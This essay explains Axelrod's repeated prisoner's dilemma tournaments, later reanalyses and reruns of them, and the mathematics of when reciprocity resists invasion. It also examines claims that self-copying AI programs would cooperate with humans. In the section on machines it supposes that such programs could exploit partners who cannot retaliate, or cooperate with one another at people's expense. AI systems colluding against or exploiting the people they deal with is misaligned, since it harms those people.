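# Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments and Cooperation Among Artificial Agents

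## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the claim about machines

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, or defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists, biologists and political scientists use it to model dealings with the same incentives. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to write computer programs that would play the game against one another repeatedly. Tit-for-tat, a simple rule that repays cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, won that tournament and then a larger second one. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) used these results to build a general account of how self-interested players can come to cooperate without any authority over them. Some writers on artificial intelligence later applied this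 account to machines, arguing that programs that copy themselves and compete would end up cooperating and that people would share in the benefit.

### A single meeting

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, came up with the game in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, both get only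 token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

Axelrod put points in place of sentences. The letters are the usual names for the four payoffs.

| A player who... | ...meets a cooperator | ...meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | gets 3 (R, the reward) | gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| defects | gets 5 (T, the temptation) | gets 1 (P, the punishment) |

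If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more either way, so a player does not need to predict the other's choice or even know the other's payoffs. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and earn 1 point each, when they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

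Two conditions on the payoffs define the game. The first, T > R > P > S, makes defection the better move whatever the other player does, but makes mutual cooperation better for both players than mutual defection. The second is 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player who takes turns earns 5 points and then 0, an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

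The two players' payoffs need not be the same size, or even the same kind. In Axelrod's example, a journalist gives a source favourable coverage and gets another inside story in return. The game also does not assume that the players are rational or make conscious choices, and Axelrod applies it to bacteria as well as to nations. These loose requirements allow a person and a program to be players in the same game.

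### Meeting again

Playing the game more than once changes the problem, though only if the players do not know when the last round will come. Say that both know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth there is no future left to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth, where cooperating therefore buys nothing, and they defect there too. The argument runs back through every round to the first. (People do not actually behave like this. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not settle into constant defection, and John Nash, who saw a draft of their report, put it down to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through a hundred moves.)

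The argument starts from a known last round, so it fails without one. The usual way to remove the known last round is to give the game a continuation probability, w, which is the chance after every round that the same two players meet for another. If w is 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, because the expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + ..., which sums to 1/(1 − w). Axelrod interprets w a little more broadly, as the weight of the next payoff relative to the present one, so that it also covers a player who cares less about later gains, but the arithmetic is the same.

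Consider a player who faces someone using tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other's last move. When w, the probability of another round, is 0.9, cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round for an expected ten rounds, or 30 in all. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine or so that follow, for a total of about 14. When w is 0.1, there will probably be no second round, and defecting earns more, with about 5.1 points against 3.3 for cooperating. Repetition leaves the temptation to defect in any one round unchanged, but it lets a player's current move affect what the other player does next. Axelrod describes this as the future casting a shadow back on the present.

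Axelrod also shuts off several other routes out of the dilemma, so that repetition has to do all the work:

- The players cannot make binding promises or enforceable threats.
- They know nothing of each other except their own past dealings, so nobody arrives with a reputation.
- Neither can leave the game or get rid of the other.
- Neither can change what the other's outcomes are worth.

The players must be able to recognise each other and remember what happened in earlier rounds. Axelrod acknowledges that real dealings break most of the game's rules. A business can check a customer's references, for example, and a customer can go elsewhere. But his programs competed in the simplified game, so the results apply primarily to it.

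### Strategies

A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history of play. Most strategies are too complicated to describe, but much of the discussion concerns four simple ones.

- *Always defect* defects in every round.
- *Always cooperate* cooperates in every round.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, and from then on defects for ever.

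Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed a laboratory experiment to identify the strategies people use in the repeated game. Always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for most of the strategies they used.

Here are six rounds of tit-for-tat against always defect, and six of tit-for-tat against a copy of itself. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the number is the score for that move.

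| Match | Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against always defect | Tit-for-tat | C 0 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | 5 |
| | Always defect | D 5 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | D 1 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat against itself | Each copy | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | C 3 | 18 |

Tit-for-tat loses a six-round match with always defect, 5 points to 10, and it can never win a match against any strategy. It defects only in answer to a defection, so it never receives the 5-point payoff more often than the other player does, and it finishes every match either level or exactly 5 points behind. But it earns 18 points in six rounds when both players cooperate throughout, while two copies of always defect earn only 6 each. Axelrod added up each strategy's points over many partners instead of counting its victories.

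Grim trigger would score the same as tit-for-tat in both of these matches. The two strategies differ when the opponent defects and then returns to cooperating. Suppose a player defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. Tit-for-tat defects in the second round and then cooperates again, so both players finish on 17 points. Grim trigger never cooperates again, so the player gets 5 points in the first round and nothing in the remaining five. Nash had already described grim trigger in those comments on the 1950 experiment, and had noticed that when both players use it in a game with no fixed end, neither gains by switching to another strategy.

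Axelrod proves that if w is high enough, no strategy, including these four, is best against every opponent. A good score therefore shows only that a strategy does well against a particular set of opponents. The best reply to always defect is to defect every time, while the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect. No strategy can do both, because the two replies begin with different moves and a player must choose its first move before learning anything about the opponent. A chess player can safely prepare for the opponent's strongest move, since one side's gain is the other's loss. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who prepares for the worst will defect, provoke defection, and score 1 point a round against someone who may have been willing to cooperate.

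### Scores as copies

The set of opponents need not stay fixed, and this is where evolution comes in. Axelrod took from biology the idea of reading a payoff as a number of offspring. Each strategy has some share of a population. The members play one another, and each strategy then leaves copies in proportion to its average score, so that one which scores twice as much as another leaves twice as many copies per member. If the population stays the same size overall, the rule is

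new share = old share × (the strategy's average score ÷ the population's average score).

A strategy that scores above the population's average becomes more common, and one that scores below it becomes less common. Biologists and game theorists call this rule the replicator dynamics.

The six-round matches above illustrate this. Suppose that half of a large population uses tit-for-tat, the other half always defects, and players meet at random. A tit-for-tat player earns 18 points half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 11.5. A player who always defects earns 10 or 6, an average of 8. Tit-for-tat's share rises from 50 to 59 per cent in the next generation, then to 69 and 78 per cent in the two after that. Its lead in average score widens from 3.5 points at the start to about 6 when its share reaches 78 per cent, because meeting a tit-for-tat player instead of a defector adds 13 points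 to a tit-for-tat player's score but only 4 to a defector's.

If tit-for-tat starts at only 5 per cent, nearly every partner is a defector. Tit-for-tat then averages 5.65 points against 6.2 for always defect, and its share slips to 4.6 per cent and keeps falling. With these numbers the tipping point is one in nine. The copying rule does not take the population's overall score into account, so below that share the defectors take over, even though a population of defectors earns a third of what a population of reciprocators would.

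The members of this population don't have to think or want anything. Axelrod lists several human processes that would have the same effect, such as people keeping the strategies that work for them, imitating those who are doing better, or losing their positions when they do badly. "Copies" is partly a figure of speech for people, but software is literally copied, which is much of the reason the model appeals to writers on AI. Predictions about programs are limited, however, because the rule only changes the proportions of strategies that the population already contains. New strategies have to come from elsewhere, such as copying errors or deliberate redesign, and a strategy that does well against its present rivals may do badly against one that nobody has tried yet.

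### From the game to machines

The argument that runs from Axelrod's tournaments to friendly machines has three steps.

1. Among programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocity outscores exploitation.
2. Programs that copy themselves and compete would therefore come to reciprocate.
3. They would therefore cooperate with humans too.

In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall expected societies of AI systems to evolve consciences over the long run if people let them, and people to be better off living among machines with a strong moral sense. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines* (2007), he drew directly on Axelrod to argue that groups of AI systems that chose whom to deal with could prosper as tit-for-tat had, and that trading with people would still benefit these systems however productive they became.

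The word "therefore" appears twice in that list, and each use needs separate evidence. Tournaments can test whether reciprocity outscores exploitation, but because no strategy is best against all others, the test has to include different entrants, payoffs and ways of scoring to be informative. A tournament also starts from a list of programs that people wrote, so its scores alone cannot settle what happens once programs are copied and new strategies appear. Answering that takes mathematics and simulation. It also takes evidence from real software, because the copying rule assumes that the number of copies a program leaves depends on how well it does in games like this one. A program might instead spread because it needs little computing power or is good at breaking into other people's computers.

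The step from machines to humans is the largest of the three. Reciprocity succeeds in the repeated game because the other player can respond to a defection. Against a partner who always cooperates, always defect earns 5 points a round while tit-for-tat earns 3, so a program that could identify such partners would score more by exploiting them and cooperating with everyone else. Axelrod makes much the same point about the United States Senate, where it is best to cooperate with a colleague who will return the favour and not with one whose future behaviour will hardly depend on it. Whether such programs would cooperate with people therefore depends largely on whether people could give or withhold anything that affected the programs' success, and the programs' record with one another cannot establish that.

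Two players can cooperate at a third party's expense. When the only two large firms in an industry both keep their prices high, they are cooperating with each other as the game defines it, and their customers pay more. Axelrod uses this case to warn that cooperation should sometimes be prevented. Two programs that will interact for a long time could likewise cooperate at people's expense.

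## Axelrod's tournaments and what reruns of them show

Axelrod recalls on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that reading about contests between chess programs gave him the idea that experts could compare strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Psychologists had already run hundreds of experiments with the game, but nearly all of their subjects were seeing it for the first time, and he wanted entries from people who knew the problem well. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first tournament and presents its results as a primer on how to play.

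### The first tournament

Axelrod received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, most of whom had published on game theory or the prisoner's dilemma. He added a program named Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each program played exactly 200 rounds against every other program and another 200 against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. He ran the contest five times to reduce the effect of chance, for a total of 120,000 rounds.

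A program earned 600 points in a match if both sides cooperated throughout, and 200 if both always defected. Tit-for-tat averaged 504 and came first. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, had submitted it, and at four lines it was the shortest program in the field. Axelrod had sent most of the entrants a report on a trial run in which tit-for-tat came second. Many of them submitted refined versions of it, but none did as well as the original.

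Tit-for-tat won without outscoring a single opponent, since it can never finish a match ahead. Its losses can be small, though. Over 200 rounds it would lose to always defect, which nobody entered, by only 199 points to 204. When total points decide the contest, a program can lose many matches by five points and still do well if it scores close to 600 in them, or in others. Tit-for-tat scored at least 595 against its own copy and against nine of the fourteen other programs, and between 225 and 441 against the remaining five, one of which was Random.

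The eight highest-ranked programs were the only nice ones, meaning that they were never the first to defect. (Axelrod also counted a program as nice if it held off until the last two rounds, since everyone knew when the match would end and some entrants took advantage of that.) The lowest-scoring nice program averaged 472 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. This gap arose mostly because, with eight nice programs in a field of fifteen, each of them earned about 600 points in more than half of its matches, counting the one against its own copy. A program that defected first lost most of those points and had to make them up elsewhere.

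Tit-for-tat's match with a program by Johann Joss shows how the points were lost. Joss's program plays tit-for-tat, except that it defects one time in ten after the other player cooperates. In the match Axelrod printed, both programs cooperated for five rounds, and then Joss's program defected in the sixth. Tit-for-tat retaliated in the seventh round, Joss's program retaliated in the eighth, and the two went on taking turns defecting. After Joss's program made another unprovoked defection in round 25, both programs defected every time. Joss's program won by 241 points to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each side 600. Axelrod called this chain of retaliation an echo. He thought most entrants had allowed for the other side's retaliation but not for the further retaliation it would provoke.

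### The two kingmakers

Being nice got a program into the top eight. A program's rank within the eight depended largely on how it did against two programs that Axelrod called kingmakers, which did poorly themselves: Jim Graaskamp's (ninth) and Leslie Downing's (tenth).

Downing's program keeps two running estimates: how often the other player cooperates after the program has cooperated, and how often after it has defected. It then chooses whatever would score most in the long run if those estimates were right. If the two estimates are close, the other player's behaviour apparently does not depend on what the program does, so defecting scores more. If the other player cooperates mostly in return for cooperation, cooperating scores more. The design is sensible, but both estimates start at one half, which is a bad setting. It amounts to assuming that the other player is unresponsive, so the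 program always defects in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat and the entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi reacted in a way that pushed the estimates apart and led Downing's program to cooperate. The other six nice programs did not, and those matches deteriorated.

| Nice entry | Average score | Score against Graaskamp's program | Score against Downing's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 597 | 597 |
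| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 |
| Friedman (grim trigger) | 473 | 307 | 207 |
| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 |

Calculations from the published scores show that tit-for-tat would not have won if either one of the two kingmakers had been missing from the field of fourteen. Without Graaskamp's program, Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry wins, averaging 514 points to tit-for-tat's 498. Without Downing's, Rudy Nydegger's entry wins with 509 points, again to tit-for-tat's 498.

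Axelrod acknowledged that tit-for-tat's win depended on which programs were entered, and he found three others that would have beaten it. One was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and would have averaged 532. Axelrod had mailed it to the entrants as a sample program. Another, which used a method from chess programs and had won the trial run, would have averaged 520. A version of Downing's program with more optimistic starting estimates would have averaged 542, the highest of the three. All three were more forgiving than most of the actual entries, or more optimistic about the opponent, and Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive for their own good.

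### The second tournament

Because the result depended so much on who had entered, Axelrod held another contest and gave every entrant a full analysis of the first. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the outcome. Axelrod invited the original entrants back, advertised in magazines for users of small computers, and received 62 entries from six countries. Adding Random made 63 programs. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. The rules let anyone submit any program, including someone else's, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat.

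The main change was the length of the matches. Under the announced rules, each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so nobody could plan a defection for the final round. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and had every pair of programs play all five. The average was 151 rounds, so the benchmark for full cooperation fell from 600 points to 453.

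Tit-for-tat won again with 434.73 points, ahead of a program by Danny Champion with 433.88. Nice programs again tended to score higher, though with more exceptions. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including all but one of the top fifteen and only one of the bottom fifteen. Across all entries, the correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation in scores.

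Entrants had drawn two lessons from the first report. Some decided to be nice and forgiving. Others expected nice, forgiving opponents and tried to exploit them, and two programs of this second kind did a lot to determine how the entries ranked. David Gladstein's Tester defects in the first round. If the other player ever retaliates, Tester cooperates once and then plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the match. Otherwise, it settles into defecting every other round. Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer cooperates for the first dozen or two dozen rounds, then makes an unprovoked defection. If the other player lets it pass, Tranquilizer defects more often, but never twice in a row while its average payoff stays above a set level.

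Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament in 1979, but it came 24th in the second, held a few months later with entrants who had read about it. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered it, and it played both Tranquilizer and Tester. Tester never defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never retaliated and scored about 227 points against it, while tit-for-tat scored 452. Tester also exploited three versions of Downing's improved program. Tranquilizer and Tester still came only 27th and 46th, because enough other programs retaliated.

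Axelrod checked how far the result depended on the mix of entries. A program's scores against just five of the others accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in overall scores. He therefore used those five to represent five large blocs of similar programs, with a sixth bloc for the unexplained remainder. He then recalculated the tournament six times, each time making one bloc five times as large. Tit-for-tat won five of the recalculated tournaments and came second in the other, which was won by an exploitative program that had finished 49th in the actual tournament. Tit-for-tat also kept its lead when he simulated later generations by copying each program in proportion to its score. These are good tests of whether a different mixture of the same programs would have changed the winner, but they cannot show what would have happened with programs that nobody sent in.

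### Axelrod's explanation and advice

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". Niceness keeps it out of unnecessary trouble. Retaliation stops the other player from profiting by repeated defection, which tit-for-two-tats failed to do against Tester. Forgiveness means being ready to cooperate again after the other player defects. Tit-for-tat defects once in reply and then returns to cooperation, while grim trigger never does. Clarity means that the other player can easily work out what tit-for-tat is doing and see that the only way to do well with it is to cooperate.

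From this he drew four pieces of advice for people who find themselves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

- *Don't be envious.* Most games that people know are contests, so they compare their score with the other player's. In this game, the way to get ahead of the other player is to defect, and the usual result is that both lose. Axelrod's better standard of comparison is how well some other strategy would have done in one's own place.
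- *Don't be the first to defect.* He qualified this one. If the dealings are likely to be short, defecting straight away earns more.
- *Reciprocate both cooperation and defection.* He was not sure that one defection for each defection is exactly the right exchange. More than one risks an escalating feud, less than one invites exploitation, and the best balance depends on who else is playing.
- *Don't be too clever.* A person deciding whether to take an umbrella need not worry that the clouds will react. The other player does react, and several of the elaborate programs ignored this. Others used rules so complicated that opponents could not tell them from Random, and nobody gains by cooperating with Random.

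The support for these claims is uneven. The evidence for niceness comes from the whole field in both tournaments. The evidence against cleverness is that a handful of clever programs failed, but short programs did not do better on average than long ones in either tournament. Clarity is hard to test with these data because a fixed program playing against tit-for-tat does not work anything out during the match. The entrants understood tit-for-tat beforehand because Axelrod had sent them a report about it.

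Axelrod wrote that tit-for-tat may have succeeded partly because other entrants expected to meet it and designed their programs to do well with it, which means cooperating with it. He said this advantage requires that other players think they may well meet tit-for-tat, can recognise it when they do, and can see that it is not exploitable. All of these conditions held in the second tournament. They may not hold among programs whose designers have never heard of tit-for-tat, or among programs that have no designers.

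### Other ways to run the contest

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, asked how much of tit-for-tat's victory in the first tournament came from the way Axelrod had set it up. (Amnon Rapoport is a different person from Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat.) They kept the original table of scores but replaced the single pool of fifteen programs with three groups of five, whose winners met in a three-way final. They ran this contest for all 756,756 ways of dividing the programs. Tit-for-tat won 11.0 per cent of the contests, Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won 30.0 per cent, and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8 per cent.

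Tit-for-tat lost heavily overall, but it reached the final in 42.1 per cent of the contests, more often than any other program. It then won only about a quarter of its finals. By the final, most of the low-scoring programs were gone, usually including the kingmakers. Nice programs earn about 600 points from one another, so little except the last two rounds could separate the finalists. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and Stein and Rapoport's both took advantage of those rounds, and their scores fit a program that cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects twice. Such a program beats tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, but against its own copy it earns four points fewer than it would by cooperating throughout. In a final between tit-for-tat, Nydegger's program and Stein and Rapoport's, Stein and Rapoport's scores 1,796 points and the other two score 1,795 each.

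A margin of one point in nearly 1,800 is thin evidence that one strategy is better than another, and the trick depends on knowing which round is the last. Axelrod had removed that knowledge by the second tournament. Stein and Rapoport's entry wins a contest among the eight nice programs alone, but this is also thin evidence, because the published scores put all eight within five points of each other, out of about 4,790. The two-stage contests do confirm the role of the kingmakers. Tit-for-tat's advantage over the other nice programs came from its matches with programs that were not nice, and it disappears when those programs leave the field.

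Rapoport and his co-authors also ranked the programs by matches won instead of points, as chess tournaments and most sports leagues do. By this measure, tit-for-tat came last, with no wins, and Joss's program, 12th on points, had the most, with twelve. The two rankings were essentially unrelated in the first tournament (a correlation of −0.10, which could easily be chance). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional errors in play, the correlation was clearly negative (−0.45), so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points. The pattern was similar in a smaller 2012 tournament run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. According to *Overview of past Tournaments*, by the maintainers of Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies, the program that came first on points there came 16th on wins, and a program designed to extort points from its opponents came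 second on wins and 18th on points.

This is a fair objection to calling tit-for-tat the best strategy without saying best at what. Rapoport and his co-authors add that Axelrod never gave a reason for choosing points, and that most of the entries in the first tournament seem designed to beat the opponent. But a player can fall behind only by cooperating while the other defects, so always defect never loses a match. If only wins count, there is no reason to cooperate and no dilemma. In a population of copied programs, points are the right measure if programs multiply according to the resources they collect, and wins are the right measure if a program gets copied by beating a particular rival and taking its place.

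Amnon Rapoport and his colleagues had less evidence about the payoffs. Infinitely many sets of numbers satisfy the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, and Axelrod used one. In experiments in the 1960s with seven versions of the game, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had found that people cooperated in anywhere from 27 to 77 per cent of rounds, depending on the payoffs. The lowest rate came with 50 for the temptation, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −50 for the sucker's payoff. If the temptation were 200 and the sucker's payoff −200, a single betrayal would cancel everything a cooperator had earned in 200 rounds of mutual cooperation. Amnon Rapoport and his co-authors conjectured that tit-for-tat might not win a tournament with those payoffs, but they did not run one. They cited a simulation study by Tobias Kretz (2011) in which different payoffs produced different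 winners.

### Running the second tournament again

All of this reanalysis used the scores from 1980. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, went back to the original programs. The code of the first tournament no longer exists. For the second, the University of Michigan still hosts a single file of the entries, written in Fortran, but not the final code that Axelrod used to run the contest. The researchers changed the file only as much as needed for a modern compiler to accept it, then had the Axelrod-Python library call each original entry directly. Rewriting the entries from their descriptions would have been easier but would have introduced new mistakes.

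Some of the entries make random choices, so the tournament's results can vary from run to run. The researchers ran it 25,000 times with the original five match lengths. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, third in 1980, won about 31 per cent. Seven other programs shared the rest. Tit-for-tat was the most likely winner in that field, but with different random numbers, Axelrod would have had a better than one-in-three chance of getting a different winner.

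If Borufsen's program had won, Axelrod's advice might not have been very different. He could still have recommended reciprocity, but he would have had a harder time recommending simplicity. Most of the time the program plays much like tit-for-tat, with extra rules for escaping from runs of mutual defection and from the alternating defections that ruined tit-for-tat's match with Joss's program. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or mostly hostile.

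The rest of the ranking held up well. Forty of the 63 programs changed places, most of them by one to three positions, and the same program came last. Two programs moved by ten places: Gladstein's Tester rose from 46th to 36th, and Champion's entry, the runner-up of 1980, fell to 12th. Champion's code has a bug that stops one of its counters from resetting between matches. The researchers corrected it but could not tell whether it had affected the original result. When they repeated Axelrod's calculation with five representative programs, it still explained about 96 per cent of the variation in scores.

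### Newcomers

The reruns show that the 1980 result was reasonably solid for the 1980 field. To test whether it holds for other fields, Knight and colleagues took the 209 strategies in the Axelrod-Python library that were not in the second tournament and added every possible combination of one, two, three or four of them to the original 63. That makes nearly 79 million tournaments, which they could score without playing each from scratch because they had already recorded how every program does against every other.

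| Newcomers added | Fields | Won by tit-for-tat | Won by Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

The 63 and 85 per cent in the first row measure different things, although the researchers describe them as a rise in tit-for-tat's chances. The 63 per cent is the share of repeated runs of one field that tit-for-tat won, with luck varying between runs. The 85 per cent is the share of different fields it won, 177 of 209, with a single winner for each. The newcomers themselves hardly ever came first, winning fewer than 2 per cent of the tournaments even when four entered at a time.

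In *A new preprint*, a post about the work, Knight concludes that Axelrod's second field was a highly specific environment that happened to suit tit-for-tat, and that generalising from it is "a mistake". The calculation supports this reading over the view that tit-for-tat is robust. With four newcomers, 63 of the 67 programs are still the originals. Tit-for-tat kept winning because each program still earned most of its points from the same opponents.

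Programs in the rerun tournament cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds, and only about the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. The entrants had all read that tit-for-tat won the first tournament and that nice programs had done well, and many designed their programs with this in mind. Tit-for-tat does well against cooperative opponents because it is never the first to defect.

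A friendly field also hides tit-for-tat's main weakness, which is that it never takes advantage of anyone. The clearest case is Random, which ignores the other player's moves. The best reply to it is to defect every time, which earns an average of 3 points a round. Tit-for-tat copies Random's moves back to it and averages 2.25. In the first tournament, grim trigger scored 598 points against Random and tit-for-tat scored 441. A program loses little by passing up these extra points when the field has only one or two such opponents, but it loses a lot when there are many.

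### Noise and a larger field

The original tournaments also left out errors. Knight and colleagues reran the 63 programs with 1 per cent noise, so that one intended move in a hundred came out as its opposite. Tit-for-tat fell to 28th because mistakes set off the same echo as in its match with Joss's program. One mistaken defection between two copies of tit-for-tat is enough to start it. The average rate of cooperation dropped from 75 to 65 per cent. Tit-for-tat cooperated 70 per cent of the time, and the winner, a program by Mark Batell that had come 47th in 1980, cooperated 61 per cent of the time. Champion's entry fell from second in 1980 to 44th.

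The researchers add that this is not quite fair to the entrants of 1980, who would probably have written more forgiving or error-correcting programs if the rules had mentioned noise. That is a good reason not to judge the programs by the new ranking. It is a weaker defence of tit-for-tat, because Axelrod recommended it for dealings between people, businesses and governments, where mistakes and misunderstandings are common.

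In the largest test, Knight and colleagues ran one tournament with 272 strategies, combining all of the library's strategies with the original entries. Tit-for-tat came 57th. Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, in 16th place.

| Field | Tit-for-tat's rank | Rank of Borufsen's program | Average rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second tournament, rerun | 1st | 2nd | 75% |
| With Stewart and Plotkin's strategies added | 4th | 2nd | 73% |
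| Second tournament, 1% noise | 28th | 8th | 65% |
| 272 strategies | 57th | 16th | 63% |
| 272 strategies, 1% noise | 70th | 25th | 60% |

(The ranks with noise come from the charts in the paper. Its text puts Borufsen's program 10th in the third row instead of 8th.)

Eleven of the top fifteen strategies in the 272-strategy tournament were trained by an algorithm rather than written by hand. The algorithm varied their rules over many matches and kept the variations that scored well. The trained strategies cooperated with each other and exploited weaker ones, while tit-for-tat cooperates but does not exploit weaker strategies.

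Reciprocity therefore did better than tit-for-tat's rank suggests. The top sixteen programs all cooperated in at least 70 per cent of rounds, compared with an average of 63 per cent for the field. The highest-ranked program, one of the trained ones, cooperated in 76 per cent. A modified tit-for-tat came third. The top fifteen also included two versions of Gradual, a strategy that answers each new defection with a longer run of punishment and then cooperates twice to restore cooperation. Programs in this field did well by cooperating with opponents that would reciprocate, and the best of them also recognised and exploited opponents that could not defend themselves. The scoring did not penalise this exploitation, which would worry anyone who expected the winners to treat weaker partners well.

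Knight and colleagues accordingly favour a different set of recommendations from Axelrod's, which some of them had worked out in an earlier study:

- Be a little envious.
- Be nice if there is no noise, or if the game is long.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection, retaliating readily in short matches and being generous when there is noise.
- It is all right to be clever.
- Adapt to how cooperative the other players are.

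Axelrod's advice to reciprocate still holds, and so does his advice to be nice, with conditions attached, but his warnings against envy and cleverness do not. The new advice is also harder to follow, because a player must first know something about the surroundings, such as how often moves go wrong and how cooperative the other players are.

Even 272 strategies are a tiny sample of those possible. Each round multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so a match of 200 rounds has about 10¹²⁰ of them. A strategy specifies one of two moves for each history, so there are roughly 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ possible strategies, the figure Knight gives in *A new preprint*. The 272 are the ones people happened to think of, publish or train, and the same program could rank quite differently in another collection of that size.

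## When reciprocity lasts: the mathematical results

A proof, unlike a tournament, can cover every possible strategy, but it has to address a narrower question. In 1981 Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton considered a large population in which everyone uses tit-for-tat and a single newcomer arrives with a different rule. They showed that no rule can earn the newcomer more than the tit-for-tat players earn from one another, provided that w, the chance of another round, is high enough.

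### How long the game must last

A newcomer that never defects against tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round, the same as everyone else, so it can only do better by defecting. Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous move, so the strongest challenger either defects in every round or alternates between defecting and cooperating. Whenever the newcomer has just cooperated, tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, as it was in the first round. The newcomer is back at the start, so if defecting was the best opening move, it is the best move again. Whenever the newcomer has just defected, tit-for-tat is about to defect. If the newcomer then cooperates, it is back at the start and defects again, so it alternates. If it defects instead, it faces the same choice in the next round, so if defecting is the best move once, it is the best move every time.

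- *Always defect* earns T in the first round, where a tit-for-tat player would earn R. With Axelrod's payoffs that is a gain of 2 points. In every later round it earns P instead of R, a loss of 2. The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w), which reaches 1 when w is 1/2, so always defect gains nothing overall if w is at least 1/2. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).
- *Alternation* gains the same 2 points in the first round. In the second round the newcomer cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates, so it earns S instead of R, a loss of 3. The second round happens with probability w, so alternation gains nothing if 3w is at least 2, which puts the threshold at 2/3. Every later pair of rounds repeats the comparison. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S).

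Tit-for-tat resists every newcomer if w is at least the larger of these fractions. With Axelrod's payoffs, that threshold is 2/3, which corresponds to an average game length of three rounds. The expected total scores show how the two challengers differ.

| Chance of another round (w) | Tit-for-tat against itself | Always defect against tit-for-tat | Alternation against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
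| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

At w = 0.6 tit-for-tat keeps out constant defectors, but a player who defects half the time gets in.

Three rounds is a low requirement, but the figure depends heavily on the payoffs. With the harshest ones that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah used in their experiments (50, 1, −1 and −50), both fractions are 49/51, and the game must last more than 25 rounds on average. The value of w can also fall during a relationship. Axelrod's example is a manufacturer close to bankruptcy, whose best customers start refusing to pay and claim that the goods were defective.

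Any strategy that is ever the first to cooperate, not only tit-for-tat, needs a long enough future to resist invasion, because it gives always defect a temptation payoff in that round and only later rounds can make up for it. Axelrod also proved that a nice strategy can resist invasion only if the very first defection can provoke it. If it never responded to a defection in round seven, for example, a newcomer that defected only in that round would earn 2 extra points.

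### Getting started among defectors

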